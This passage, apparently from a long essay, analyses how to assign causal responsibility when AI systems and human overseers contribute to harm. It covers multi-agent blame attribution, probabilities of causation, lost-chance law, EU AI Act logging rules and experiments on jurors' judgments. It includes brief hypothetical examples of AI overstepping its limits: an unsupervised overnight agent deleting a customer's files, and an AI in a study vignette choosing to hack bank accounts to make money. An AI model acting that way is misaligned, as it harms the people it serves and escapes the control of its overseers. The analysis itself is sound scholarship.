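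Audita therefore reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each participant. Du and Chen test this with two simulated incidents that have identical messages, in which two agents order dangerous speeds. In one incident, both orders take effect and either would have caused the harm alone, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. In the other, a lockout stops the second order from reaching its machine, so the first agent has a degree of 1 and the second has a breach that changed nothing. A method that uses only the messages must give both incidents the same verdict. Audita distinguishes them by also checking recorded changes in the machines' state.

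In simulated robot incidents, Audita's degrees matched the correct ones exactly. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while language models asked to find the culprit named someone every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees using the same definition as Audita, so the results show that the software applies the definition properly, but not that the definition is right.

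Du and Chen also studied groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults introduced deliberately. The total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility averaged 0.159 for Audita, 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values and 0.589 for a language-model judge. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with another agent whose duty was to combine the answers correctly. Blaming only one agent in those cases would have meant overlooking a failed safeguard.

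Harms with several sufficient causes may be less common in practice than in philosophy. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, and in every accident that involved several failures, all of them were necessary. The but-for test would have handled those accidents without Halpern's account of causation. However, investigators who stop at the first adequate explanation may never record a second one.

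The verdicts also depend on the rules that people register before the accident. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same but changed the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents.

Exact replay requires the same model weights, software versions and random seeds. Audita even runs replays one at a time, because a model that processes several requests together can round its calculations differently. If a company uses a model that it cannot control this closely, the investigator has to run the incident many times with and without the change, and compare how often the harm occurs. For n runs of each kind and an error rate of α, Du and Chen allow for sampling error of

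ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

in each frequency. With 100 runs of each kind and α = 0.05, ε is about 0.15. The harm must therefore be about 30 percentage points rarer with the change, plus whatever minimum effect the investigator requires, before the software reports a cause.

The record must also include every way the participants influenced one another. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, the software missed some responsibility but assigned none wrongly. Audita deals with missing records in another way, by reporting a range of possible degrees of responsibility. Its advantage disappears when it has only a log and cannot replay anything. On 184 such logs, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

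### When the changed component is a person

An investigator cannot put Ana back at the end of a long shift and erase her knowledge of what happened to the patient. Du and Chen avoid this problem by replacing the supervisor with a rule. The software uses the recorded sensor reports to work out what halt the registered rules would have required, then inserts that halt into the replay.

The rule models an ideal overseer who is always attentive and never doubts what they see. Like Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver, it is more useful for clearing a supervisor than for blaming one, because a real supervisor could fall short of that standard without being at fault.

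This method also holds the sensor reports fixed. If they did not show a person in the work area, the rule would not require a halt, and replacing the supervisor would change nothing. This is right if the supervisor had no other way to see the danger, but if the supervisor could have looked through a window, the reports omit some of what a careful person would have known.

The investigator can also replay the incident with the halt sent at different times. If halts sent up to four seconds after the warning prevent the injury and later ones do not, the supervisor had four seconds to act. The investigator can then run a blind re-review and count how many other supervisors press the button within four seconds of the same warning. The replay establishes whether the halt would have come in time and whether the control would have worked, while the re-review provides evidence about whether a person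 would have noticed the danger and acted.

A replay works best when the overseer makes one simple choice. If Ana rejects the order and the AI system replies with a reason for the dose, the investigator needs her answer to continue the replay, but the record does not contain one. The investigator could run separate replays in which she insists, asks for evidence or gives way. If the patient is safe in all of them, her exact answer does not matter. If the patient is safe only when she insists, the investigator has to find out how often careful pharmacists would insist after reading that reply.

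## Putting a probability on prevention

An investigator can estimate how likely it is that attention would have prevented the harm by multiplying the probabilities of the separate links or by comparing how often patients come to harm with and without review.

### Multiplying the links

Take the version of the case in which orders go through unless the pharmacist blocks them, and suppose the record showed the kidney result. The investigator might arrive at these estimates:

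| Link | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A careful pharmacist would have caught the error | 0.60 | Blind re-review (12 of 20 reviewers) |
| The pharmacist would have overridden the system | 0.85 | Earlier disputes over doses |
| The block would have come in time | 0.90 | Logs |
| The block would have kept the drug from the patient | 0.95 | Tests of the command |

Each probability assumes that all the links above it held. The re-review already covers the decision to stop the order, so the second figure allows only for what the re-review leaves out, such as a doctor who insists on the original dose. The probability that a proper check would have prevented the harm is therefore 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.44.

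Each link would probably have held, but the chain as a whole probably would not. Even four links with a probability of 84% each give a product just below one half. In *Gregg v Scott*, a House of Lords case about a late cancer diagnosis, Lord Nicholls quoted an older description of how a court decides what happened in the past: "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." A judge who did this at every link would conclude that the lapse caused the harm. Applying the standard once, to the whole chain, is arithmetically correct and would lead to the opposite conclusion.

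The 0.60 catch rate comes from only 20 reviewers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.78. Multiplying both ends by the other three probabilities gives a range of about 0.28 to 0.57 for the probability of prevention. The best estimate is still 0.44, but more evidence could raise it above 0.5. That would require a catch rate above 69% if the other figures stayed the same. If the investigator had tested 100 reviewers and 60 had caught the error, the range would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.50.

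The other three figures are estimates too, so the full range is wider. Multiplying the four lowest values would make that range too wide, because the four are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A better method is to draw each figure at random from its own range, multiply the four draws, repeat this several thousand times, and report the spread of the products.

### Links that depend on each other

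The calculation goes wrong if the investigator takes each probability from a general average, because the links are rarely independent. Suppose half of the pharmacy's shifts are quiet and half are busy. On quiet shifts, careful pharmacists catch 80% of errors like this one and can always block the order in time. On busy shifts, they catch 40% and can block 70% of those in time. The averages over all shifts are 60% and 85%, which multiply to 51%. But most catches happen on quiet shifts, so pharmacists catch and block 54% of the errors in time. The correct figure for the third link, the chance that a caught error is blocked in time, is therefore 54% divided by 60%, or 90%.

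Dependence can also lower the result. An error that takes a long time to find leaves less time to block the order, and a subtle error may be harder to prove to a sceptical doctor. To avoid estimating these connections, the investigator can run all the steps as one exercise, in which reviewers who spot the error must also answer the doctor's objections and block the order before the deadline. The share of all reviewers who succeed replaces the first three figures in the table.

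In the example, the probability of prevention depends heavily on whether the pharmacist was working a quiet or a busy shift. The complete chain gives about 0.65 for a quiet shift and 0.23 for a busy one. Their average, 0.44, is not a good estimate for either kind of shift.

### Comparing harm with and without review

An investigator who has good records can skip the links and compare outcomes to estimate the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the lapse, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much can be learned about this probability from statistical data.

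Suppose 20 in every 1,000 orders harm a patient when nobody reviews them, and 8 in 1,000 do so when a pharmacist does. Suppose also that the comparison is unconfounded, meaning that the reviewed and unreviewed orders would have had the same harm rates under the same treatment. If R₀ is the harm rate without review, R₁ is the lower rate with review, and PN is the probability of necessity, then

(R₀ − R₁) / R₀ ≤ PN ≤ min(R₀, 1 − R₁) / R₀

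The lower bound is (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6, and the upper bound is 1.

The gap exists because review might cause some harm of its own, for example by delaying an urgent drug or "correcting" a dose that was right. If review never causes harm, the 8 remaining harms are ones it failed to prevent, so it prevented 12 of the 20 and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.6. If review caused 3 of the 8, only 5 of the original 20 remain, so it prevented 15 and the probability is 0.75. If it caused all 8, it prevented all 20 and the probability is 1. The assumption that review never causes harm is called monotonicity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that without such an assumption, even a randomised experiment generally gives only bounds.

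Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether the risk with an exposure was more than twice the risk without it. Here the exposure is the lack of review, and the ratio is 20/8, or 2.5. If the comparison is unconfounded, a ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half. A ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below one half unless monotonicity also holds, so a patient who fails the courts' test may still have a good case.

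These bounds also treat the two harm rates as exactly known. If each rate were estimated from 1,000 orders, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the figure of 0.6 at about 0.10 to 0.82. Even with 10,000 orders for each rate, the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.69. Serious harm is rare, so a single hospital may never collect enough cases to settle the question this way.

### When the reviewed orders are different

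Pharmacists do not choose at random which records to open. If they concentrate on difficult orders, the reviewed orders were riskier from the start, and the comparison understates the benefit of review. If they skip records on busy nights, when orders also tend to be complicated, the comparison overstates the benefit.

Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this with an experiment. Suppose pharmacists review half of all orders, with the same harm rates as before, so the overall rate is 14 per 1,000. The hospital then has pharmacists review every order in a random sample, which shows what the harm rate would be if they reviewed every order in the hospital.

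| Harms per 1,000 if every order were reviewed | Harms per 1,000 that review would have left among the orders nobody reviewed | Lower bound on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.4 |

In the top row, pharmacists had concentrated on the difficult orders. With review, the orders they skipped would have led to 4 harms per 1,000 instead of 20, so review would have prevented at least 16 of the 20, a probability of at least 0.8. In the bottom row, they had skipped the difficult orders, and the same hospital records support a lower bound of only 0.4. If monotonicity holds, these lower bounds are the exact values. Without the experiment or a good reason to think the reviewed and skipped orders were alike, the records place no limits on the probability of necessity.

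An experiment on its own can also mislead. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of a Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of only 0.125 that the drug killed him. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users. The two groups are the same size, so deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The trial shows the same death rate when nobody takes the drug, so none of the users would have died without it, and the probability that it killed Mr A is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, but the lesson applies to oversight because review may affect the orders that pharmacists choose to skip quite differently from orders in general.

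### Why an average may not fit the case

The rates give at least 0.6 and the chain gives 0.44, but these figures need not conflict, because the rates cover every kind of error, including ones that almost any pharmacist would catch. Suppose 10 of the 20 harms come from tenfold overdoses and 10 from doses that ignore kidney function. If review reduces the overdose harms to 2 and the kidney harms to 6, it prevents at least 80% of the overdose harms and at least 40% of the kidney harms. The overall figure is still at least 60%, but the figure for kidney cases like this patient's is at least 40%, which is close to the chain's.

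Dividing cases in this way can also narrow the bounds. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derive narrower bounds by using other measured features of the cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does something similar with partial knowledge of what causes what.

An investigator cannot keep narrowing the class of comparable cases, because a class limited to newly qualified pharmacists serving kidney patients on busy night shifts may contain only the incident itself. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls accepted that statistics cannot show whether one patient would have followed the trend or been an exception. He would still have used them when nothing better was available, weighting them by their quality, the number of patients and how closely those patients resembled the claimant. For a lapse in oversight,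 the investigator should use the narrowest class that still has enough cases, and say which features of the incident it leaves out.

### What a verdict needs

A safety team can use the probability directly. It can treat each skipped check as having a 44% chance of letting through a preventable harm whenever the system makes this error, and compare that risk with the cost of checking. A civil court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard has to decide whether the lapse caused the harm. Because 44% is below that standard, the court would find that it did not, and the patient would receive nothing.

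For a single case that may be the best a court can do, since finding against the pharmacist would be wrong more often than right. Over many cases, though, the mistakes all favor the same party. If skipped checks precede 100 such harms, careful checks would have prevented about 44 of them, but the hospital pays for none. If each check had a 55% chance of preventing the harm, the hospital would pay for all 100, including about 45 that would have happened anyway. A hospital whose improved controls raised that chance from 44% to 55% would therefore go from paying nothing for skipped checks to paying in full.

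### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts avoid this result by treating the reduced chance of a good outcome as a loss in its own right. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed over about three years to order tests that could have revealed a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It valued the full loss from his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, $328,125, for the lost chance. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the award.

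The court objected that under the all-or-nothing rule, a family recovers everything if the patient had a 51% chance of surviving and nothing if the chance was 49%. The rule would also leave doctors who treat very sick people with little to fear from the law, however careless they were. And the negligence had made it impossible to find out whether the patient would have lived. The doctor's side argued that paying for chances weakens the standard of proof. The court answered that the family must still prove that negligence more likely than not reduced the patient's chance, and that only the definition of the injury changes.

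To calculate damages, the court subtracts the chance of avoiding the loss after the negligence from the chance before it, then multiplies the difference by the full value of the loss. In its example, negligence reduces a patient's chance of survival from 45% to 15%. Full damages would be $600,000, so the family receives 30% of that, or $180,000. The pharmacist's patient had a 44% chance of escaping harm with a proper check and no chance without one, so the award would be 44% of full damages.

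The House of Lords had rejected a similar claim three years earlier, by three votes to two. A family doctor, Dr Scott, told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer of the lymph system, and treatment began about nine months late. On the statistical evidence, the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Gregg lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

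Lord Hoffmann, for the majority, argued that the disease followed causal laws, so prompt treatment either would or would not have saved Gregg, even if nobody knew which. The law deals with missing knowledge by making the claimant prove the case. He added that awarding damages for possible causes would overturn earlier decisions and have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, so Parliament should decide. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, replied that a doctor's duty is to improve a patient's prospects, which is an empty duty if a patient with poor prospects can never recover damages for losing them.

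Lord Nicholls also complained that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could win damages, while one whose chance fell from 40% to zero could not. The probability of necessity makes this look even stranger. If prompt treatment never makes anyone worse, then of 100 patients whose chance fell from 60% to 40%, 60 fail to recover, 20 of them because of the delay, which is one in three. Of 100 patients whose chance fell from 40% to zero, all fail to recover, 40 of them because of the delay, so negligence is more likely to have harmed the patient who has no claim.

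The Massachusetts formula has a related flaw. In the court's example, 85 of 100 patients die, 30 of them because of the negligence. The probability that negligence caused any given death is 30/85, or about 35%, but the formula awards only 30% of full damages. The two percentages are equal when the lapse removed the whole chance, as it did in the pharmacy.

### Lost chances outside medicine

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court limited its decision to medical malpractice. It reasoned that medicine has reliable survival statistics, that doctors undertake to seek the best outcome for their patients, that many patients start with less than an even chance, and that patients are the people least able to prevent the harm. A pharmacist's situation is close to this, although a catch rate from 20 reviewers is much weaker evidence than survival figures for a well-studied cancer. The safety driver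 of a test car has not undertaken to seek the best outcome for a pedestrian. The doctrine also varies between states. Michigan has a statute, considered by its Supreme Court in *Stone v. Williamson* (2008), that bars claims for a lost opportunity unless the opportunity meets a threshold.

English law is almost the other way round, since courts compensate some lost chances outside medicine but did not compensate Gregg for his. The House of Lords judges cited a woman who lost her chance to compete in a beauty contest and a client whose solicitor missed the deadline for a lawsuit. Lord Hoffmann observed that most such cases involve money, where a chance can resemble property, like a lottery ticket. In a comment published the day of the decision, the legal scholar Robert Stevens credited Baroness Hale with the similar point that losing a chance of money is a financial loss, but losing a chance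 to avoid an injury is not a physical injury.

Lord Hoffmann also distinguished between what the defendant would have done and what an independent third party would have done. If the outcome depends on the defendant, or on someone the defendant answers for, such as the pharmacist who might have noticed the kidney result, the claimant must prove that this person would more likely than not have acted as needed. If it depends on an independent third party, such as an outside doctor who would have had to agree to change the dose, the claimant may be able to recover for the lost chance that this person would have helped, although courts have mostly used that rule for financial losses. Lord Hoffmann conceded that the distinction looks arbitrary and rests on policy. Stevens was unconvinced that human decisions deserve special treatment, and cited an old judicial remark that a person's state of mind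 is as much a fact as the state of their digestion.

### Whether liability makes anyone check

The choice of rule also affects whether overseers do their job. Suppose an unchecked order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500,000 of harm, an expected cost of $50. A check that prevents 44% of such harm is worth $22, so a hospital should be willing to pay $10 for it. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a hospital that skips the check pays no damages. If it must pay for lost chances, it pays an expected $22 in damages, which equals the value of the check.

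The all-or-nothing rule can also produce too much checking. If the check prevented 55% of the harm, it would be worth $27.50, but a hospital that skipped it would face the full $50 in expected damages, so the hospital might pay $40 for the check. Loss of chance does not necessarily remove this problem. The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Loss of Chance* tells jurors to consider a lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death or injury itself, so a patient who proves causation still receives full damages.

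Economists have modelled a simpler rule with no causation test, under which the operator of an AI system pays whenever harm follows from the system's advice. The hospital in the example would expect to pay $50 without the check and $28 with it, so checking again saves it an expected $22. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that this rule gives an expert the right incentive to check, but gives the developer no reason to improve the system if buyers cannot observe its accuracy. Making the developer pay instead gives the developer a reason to improve the system, but does not give the expert the right incentive to check.

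They conclude that operator liability can do better than developer liability only when it leads to worthwhile checking, which happens when the AI is moderately accurate. The expert ignores a very unreliable AI, and checking a very reliable one is not worth the effort. With the values from one of their illustrations, their formulas imply that a liable expert checks favourable advice when the AI has sound information between about 14% and 89% of the time. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. Better human checking can also make things worse, because a liable developer who expects the expert to catch errors has less reason to prevent them. Letting operators escape liability by checking leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift the blame.

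Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, add users who overestimate the AI's accuracy. Making the user fully liable works best in their model when users don't have this bias. Biased users put too little effort into judging whether to act on the AI's prediction, because they expect to pay for fewer errors than will occur. In the pharmacy example, a hospital that thinks the system errs half as often as it does will value the check at $11 instead of $22, and will skip it if it costs $15.

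Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can help, but not always. It gives users less reason to take care, so in the model they take more care only if the manufacturer responds by making the AI less accurate and they compensate for it. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how real overseers respond to the threat of paying damages. A salaried pharmacist may never pay damages, in which case the incentive works only if the hospital responds to its own liability by providing time, staff and rules for checking.

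## Records, burdens of proof and errors of judgment

The estimate that a proper check had a 44% chance of protecting the pharmacist's patient depended on records, from the contents of the screens to tests of the block command. If the hospital had kept none of these records, the investigator could not have calculated that chance, and a court would have had to decide which side loses when the evidence is missing.

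### What each link needs

| Question | Records that help to answer it | What stays unsettled without them |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a lapse? | When the pharmacist opened each screen, and what they clicked | Whether the pharmacist skipped the record or read it and missed the result |
| Was the error visible? | The AI system's order and the contents of each screen at the moment of approval | Whether there was anything to see, and what to show reviewers in a re-review |
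| Would a careful pharmacist have noticed? | The length of the queue, the time allowed per order, and which alerts were on | Whether a re-review's catch rate applies to that shift |
| Would they have acted on it? | Past overrides, the reasons for them, and what happened next | Whether a doctor would have reinstated the order |
| Was there time? | Times of the order, the laboratory result, the approval and the dose | When the time window opened and closed |
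| Did the control work? | The software version, its settings, and tests of the stop control | Whether rejecting the order would have kept the drug from the patient |

The contents of the screen are easy to lose. Staff keep adding to a patient's record after an injury, so anyone who opens it a month later will find the kidney result, even if it was not there on the day. The hospital needs a stored copy of the screen or enough dated entries to rebuild it. It also needs the order exactly as the AI system wrote it, because the developer may have changed the model since, and even an unchanged model may write a different order the second time.

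Inaccurate clocks can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the laboratory's computer records the kidney result at 9:04 and the pharmacy's computer records the approval at 9:05. The pharmacist seems to have had the result for a minute before approving. But if the laboratory's clock was two minutes slow, the result arrived at 9:06, after the approval, and even a careful pharmacist would not have found it. The investigator should compare the clocks soon after the injury, before anyone corrects them.

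Click logs are better evidence of carelessness than of care. If a pharmacist approved an order without opening the patient's record, the log is enough to prove carelessness. If the record was open for 40 seconds, the pharmacist may have been reading it or talking on the phone. Override histories have a similar limitation when the software asks for a reason only after a rejection, because careful and careless approvals then look the same.

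The investigator should test the stop control promptly, because a routine update may repair it first. The investigator should also save a copy of the version that was running at the time of the harm, with its settings. Whoever holds the logs may have the most to lose from them, so it helps if the system signs its entries to expose later changes, as Audita's agents do.

Missing records don't always matter. If a test shows that the reject command was broken and the pharmacist had no other way to stop the order, we can rule out the lapse as a cause without knowing what was on the screen. Otherwise, missing records usually hurt whoever has to prove causation.

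### When the missing overseer is also the missing witness

The patient normally bears the burden of proof and must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the lapse. An organisation that keeps poor records can therefore benefit from them. The Supreme Court of California dealt with a version of this problem in *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970).

A father and his five-year-old son drowned in the pool of a Palm Springs motel. Nobody saw it happen. State law required the motel either to provide a lifeguard or to put up a sign saying that there was none, and it had done neither. A jury found for the motel, but the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held that the motel had to prove that its breach had not caused the deaths. The court reasoned that a lifeguard's main job is to rescue people, but that an attentive one also sees how accidents happen.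 By providing no lifeguard, the motel had removed the person who was most likely to have saved the father and son and who could have explained why they drowned.

The court also refused to treat the missing sign as the only breach. If the court had treated it that way, the motel could have argued that a sign would not have saved anyone, so the choice of comparison mattered as much as the burden of proof.

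The parallel with AI oversight is closest when nobody was on duty and the overseer's job included keeping notes. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run overnight, its rules require someone to watch and write down anything unusual, and nobody turns up. By morning the agent has deleted a customer's files, and no one can tell whether there were warning signs. A watcher might have stopped the deletion and would at least have recorded what led to it, so the same breach removed both the protection and the evidence, as in *Haft*.

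The parallel is weaker if software should have kept the record, because the watcher's absence did not cause the log to go missing. The missing log is then a separate failure, possibly by the developer. The parallel is weaker still for the pharmacist, who was present and whose approval is on file. In that case, it is uncertain whether a careful pharmacist would have noticed the kidney result, and no witness could have seen this because it is hypothetical.

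If a court does extend *Haft* to AI, the burden of proof should fall on the organisation, as it fell on the motel, because a salaried overseer rarely decides what the system records. This shift would not make the organisation automatically liable. If good evidence supports the 44% estimate, the hospital can prove that the patient would probably have come to harm anyway, because the chance of that was 56%. The shift decides the case only when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin to support any estimate.

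### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will fill some gaps in the records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (which develop the systems) and deployers (which use them) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept only that long may be gone before a patient finds out what went wrong and sees a lawyer.

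The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act does not generally require them to record what an overseer saw or clicked. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, and these include who verified the results. A hospital could probably comply with the logging rules and still not know whether its pharmacist had opened the patient's record.

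Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act also splits the duty of oversight between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An investigator will therefore often need the provider's records to learn what the screen could display, and the deployer's to learn who was on duty and how busy they were.

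None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education.
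- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, which would probably include the pharmacy's software if it counts as a medical device.

The Omnibus left the four articles on logging and oversight unchanged, but it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for regulated products whose own safety rules give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover Article 26, so deployers will keep their duties. The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents, which could preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost after six months.

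The AI Act has no rule about proving causation in a claim for damages. The revised Product Liability Directive does, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and now covers software, including AI. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, the new rules apply to products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, so the old ones will govern many systems for years. Several countries look likely to miss the deadline. In *EU Product Liability Directive*, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that twelve other states had draft laws.

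Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. Article 10 then eases the burden of proof in several ways:

- If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
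- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the injured person shows they are likely.

If the patient sues the company that made the ordering software and the company refuses to hand over its logs, the court would presume a defect. It would probably presume causation too, since a toxic dose is a typical result of defective dosing software. The company could rebut each presumption, but the patient would not have to prove anything about the pharmacist. The company also could not pay the patient less by blaming the pharmacist, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution.

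These presumptions, though, connect a *defect* to the harm, not an overseer's lapse, so they do not help a patient who sues the hospital for the pharmacist's carelessness. National law still governs that claim. The counterfactual question may also return if the software company pays the patient and then asks the hospital to contribute.

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with fault. The draft would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For deployers of high-risk systems, fault included failing to monitor the system as the instructions required or to suspend it when necessary. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that it has no successor.

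The draft would have done little for the pharmacist's patient even if it had become law. The AI system had already written the order when the pharmacist failed to open the record, so the lapse could not have influenced that output. The draft's preamble also excluded cases in which a person considered the AI's advice and then acted on it, on the ground that causation is no harder to prove there than without AI. The presumption would have been more useful against a hospital that ignored three absurd doses in the morning and left the system running, because suspending the system would have prevented the afternoon's orders.

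### Negligence in AI-assisted decisions

Rick Wagner, a US personal injury lawyer, argues in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that ordinary negligence law can handle AI-assisted decisions. He distinguishes assistance, where a person understands a system's limits and evaluates its output, from substitution, where the output settles the matter despite a nominal review. Substitution tends to develop because staff are busy or because disagreeing with the system takes time, and rarely comes from a written policy.

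Wagner's precedent is Colossus, a program that insurers adopted around the turn of the century to value injury claims. Insurers called it advisory, but litigation and regulators' investigations found that it often strongly influenced what adjusters offered. Wagner then imagines a health insurer whose AI flags claims for scrutiny. Adjusters are officially supposed to review each flagged claim independently, but they have heavy caseloads and must write an explanation only to ignore the flag. As a result, a patient is treated late and gets worse.

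Wagner would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether reliance on the system was a "substantial factor" in producing it. An adjuster's approval would not usually break the chain of causation, because the insurer could have foreseen that adjusters would go along with the system.

His distinction helps identify what to look for in the records. If pharmacists approved 4,998 of the last 5,000 orders, the system may simply be accurate. But if pharmacists with enough time to read the records would have rejected 50 of those 5,000, the hospital's review was probably a formality. That would be a good reason to hold the hospital responsible for how it organised the work, but it would not establish that reading this patient's record would have changed this order. Wagner's test does not require anyone to determine that, so under it a system can be a substantial factor in an injury that no reviewer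 could have prevented.

### How people judge humans and machines

People still have to judge complete records, and experiments suggest that a machine's involvement affects their judgment. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Avery gave 30 jury-eligible Americans 16 short reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over beforehand. The reports varied in how difficult the situation was, how much recent practice the driver had, and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

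The average was 12.5, and it was below 28 for every report. It hardly changed when new participants compared the driver with the AI's developers (12.5) or with the company that created it (15.4).

Another 35 people read one report each and answered questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. One question asked for the "factual cause", which Avery defined as the but-for test does, yet people pointed to the driver about as strongly as when they assigned blame. A sample of 35 could easily hide a modest difference between the two answers, but a juror who answers the but-for question by deciding who deserves blame is not applying the test.

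A low score is not necessarily a mistake, since some of the drivers had been in control for half an hour or more. Avery's second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the adviser. In both versions, a judge set bail at $40,000, as recommended, when $5,000 would have been more usual. For half of the 130 participants the recommendation came from an AI, and for the rest from a human expert. On the same kind of scale, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human, so people put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI.

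Avery attributes this to moral capacity, arguing that people see a machine as unable to do wrong and look for the nearest person who can. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity far below that of the judge or the expert, and higher ratings were correlated with more attributed fault. This correlation fits his explanation but does not prove it.

Carro and Lagnado found that people sometimes judge the AI more harshly than the human. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. People seem to blame whoever chose the harmful act rather than whichever party is human, which may count against an overseer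 who is on record as approving it.

The same version gives some hope for the but-for test, because participants could separate the counterfactual question from blame when each had its own scale. They blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47), but thought the losses about equally unlikely if either had been absent (24 and 22 out of 100). In the version where the AI chose to hack, however, their counterfactual answers followed their blame ratings.

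The amount of detail people read about the AI also seems to affect how much they see its user as a cause of the harm. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the causal rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user's conduct was the same. In another study, the user left the AI unsupervised, and a developer had skipped security tests. People rated this user as less of a cause than the user in the earlier version without a developer. Both comparisons use groups recruited at different times, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. None of these users had been assigned to oversee the AI.

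### Safeguards for whoever decides

Avery tested one remedy by giving half of a new group of 80 people a summary of research on how handovers disadvantage the recipient. Those who read it averaged 49.4, close to an equal split between judge and AI, compared with 38.3 for those who did not. However, they had read a plain statement that handovers make people likely to fail, so they may just have given the answer they thought was expected. Their answers also varied more, and Avery suggests that some readers may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in that position perform badly.

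A court or safety team would do better to present evidence about the particular task, such as "12 of 20 pharmacists caught this error", than a general warning that people trust machines too much. Such evidence can count for or against the overseer. If an AI flagged the problem and the overseer dismissed the flag, the evidence should include how often the AI's flags are wrong, because frequent false alarms give even a careful person a reason to doubt the next one.

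The experiments also support asking about duty, causation and blame separately, with a written answer to each. On Avery's single scale, people could assign more fault to one party only by taking it from the other. Carro and Lagnado's participants had separate scales, so they could at least give different answers to different questions. An investigator could also have one group decide whether a proper check would have prevented the harm before anyone tells them what the pharmacist did. The group would need the screens, the times and the tests of the reject command, but would not need to know that the pharmacist never opened the record.

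An investigator can test whether the AI system's involvement affects the verdict by giving one group the facts of the case and a second group the same facts with a human colleague in place of the AI. If the first group thinks a pharmacist's check would have saved the patient and the second does not, the evidence cannot explain the difference. The same method can test whether describing the software as one system or as several parts affects the verdict.

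Better logs alone are unlikely to be enough. Avery expects competent lawyers to obtain machine logs anyway, and finds it hard to say whether that will improve outcomes. Discussion among jurors may not correct the bias either. All these experiments measured individual opinions, and Avery points to research in which groups ended up with more extreme views than their members started with.

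## What an overseer answers for when attention would not have helped

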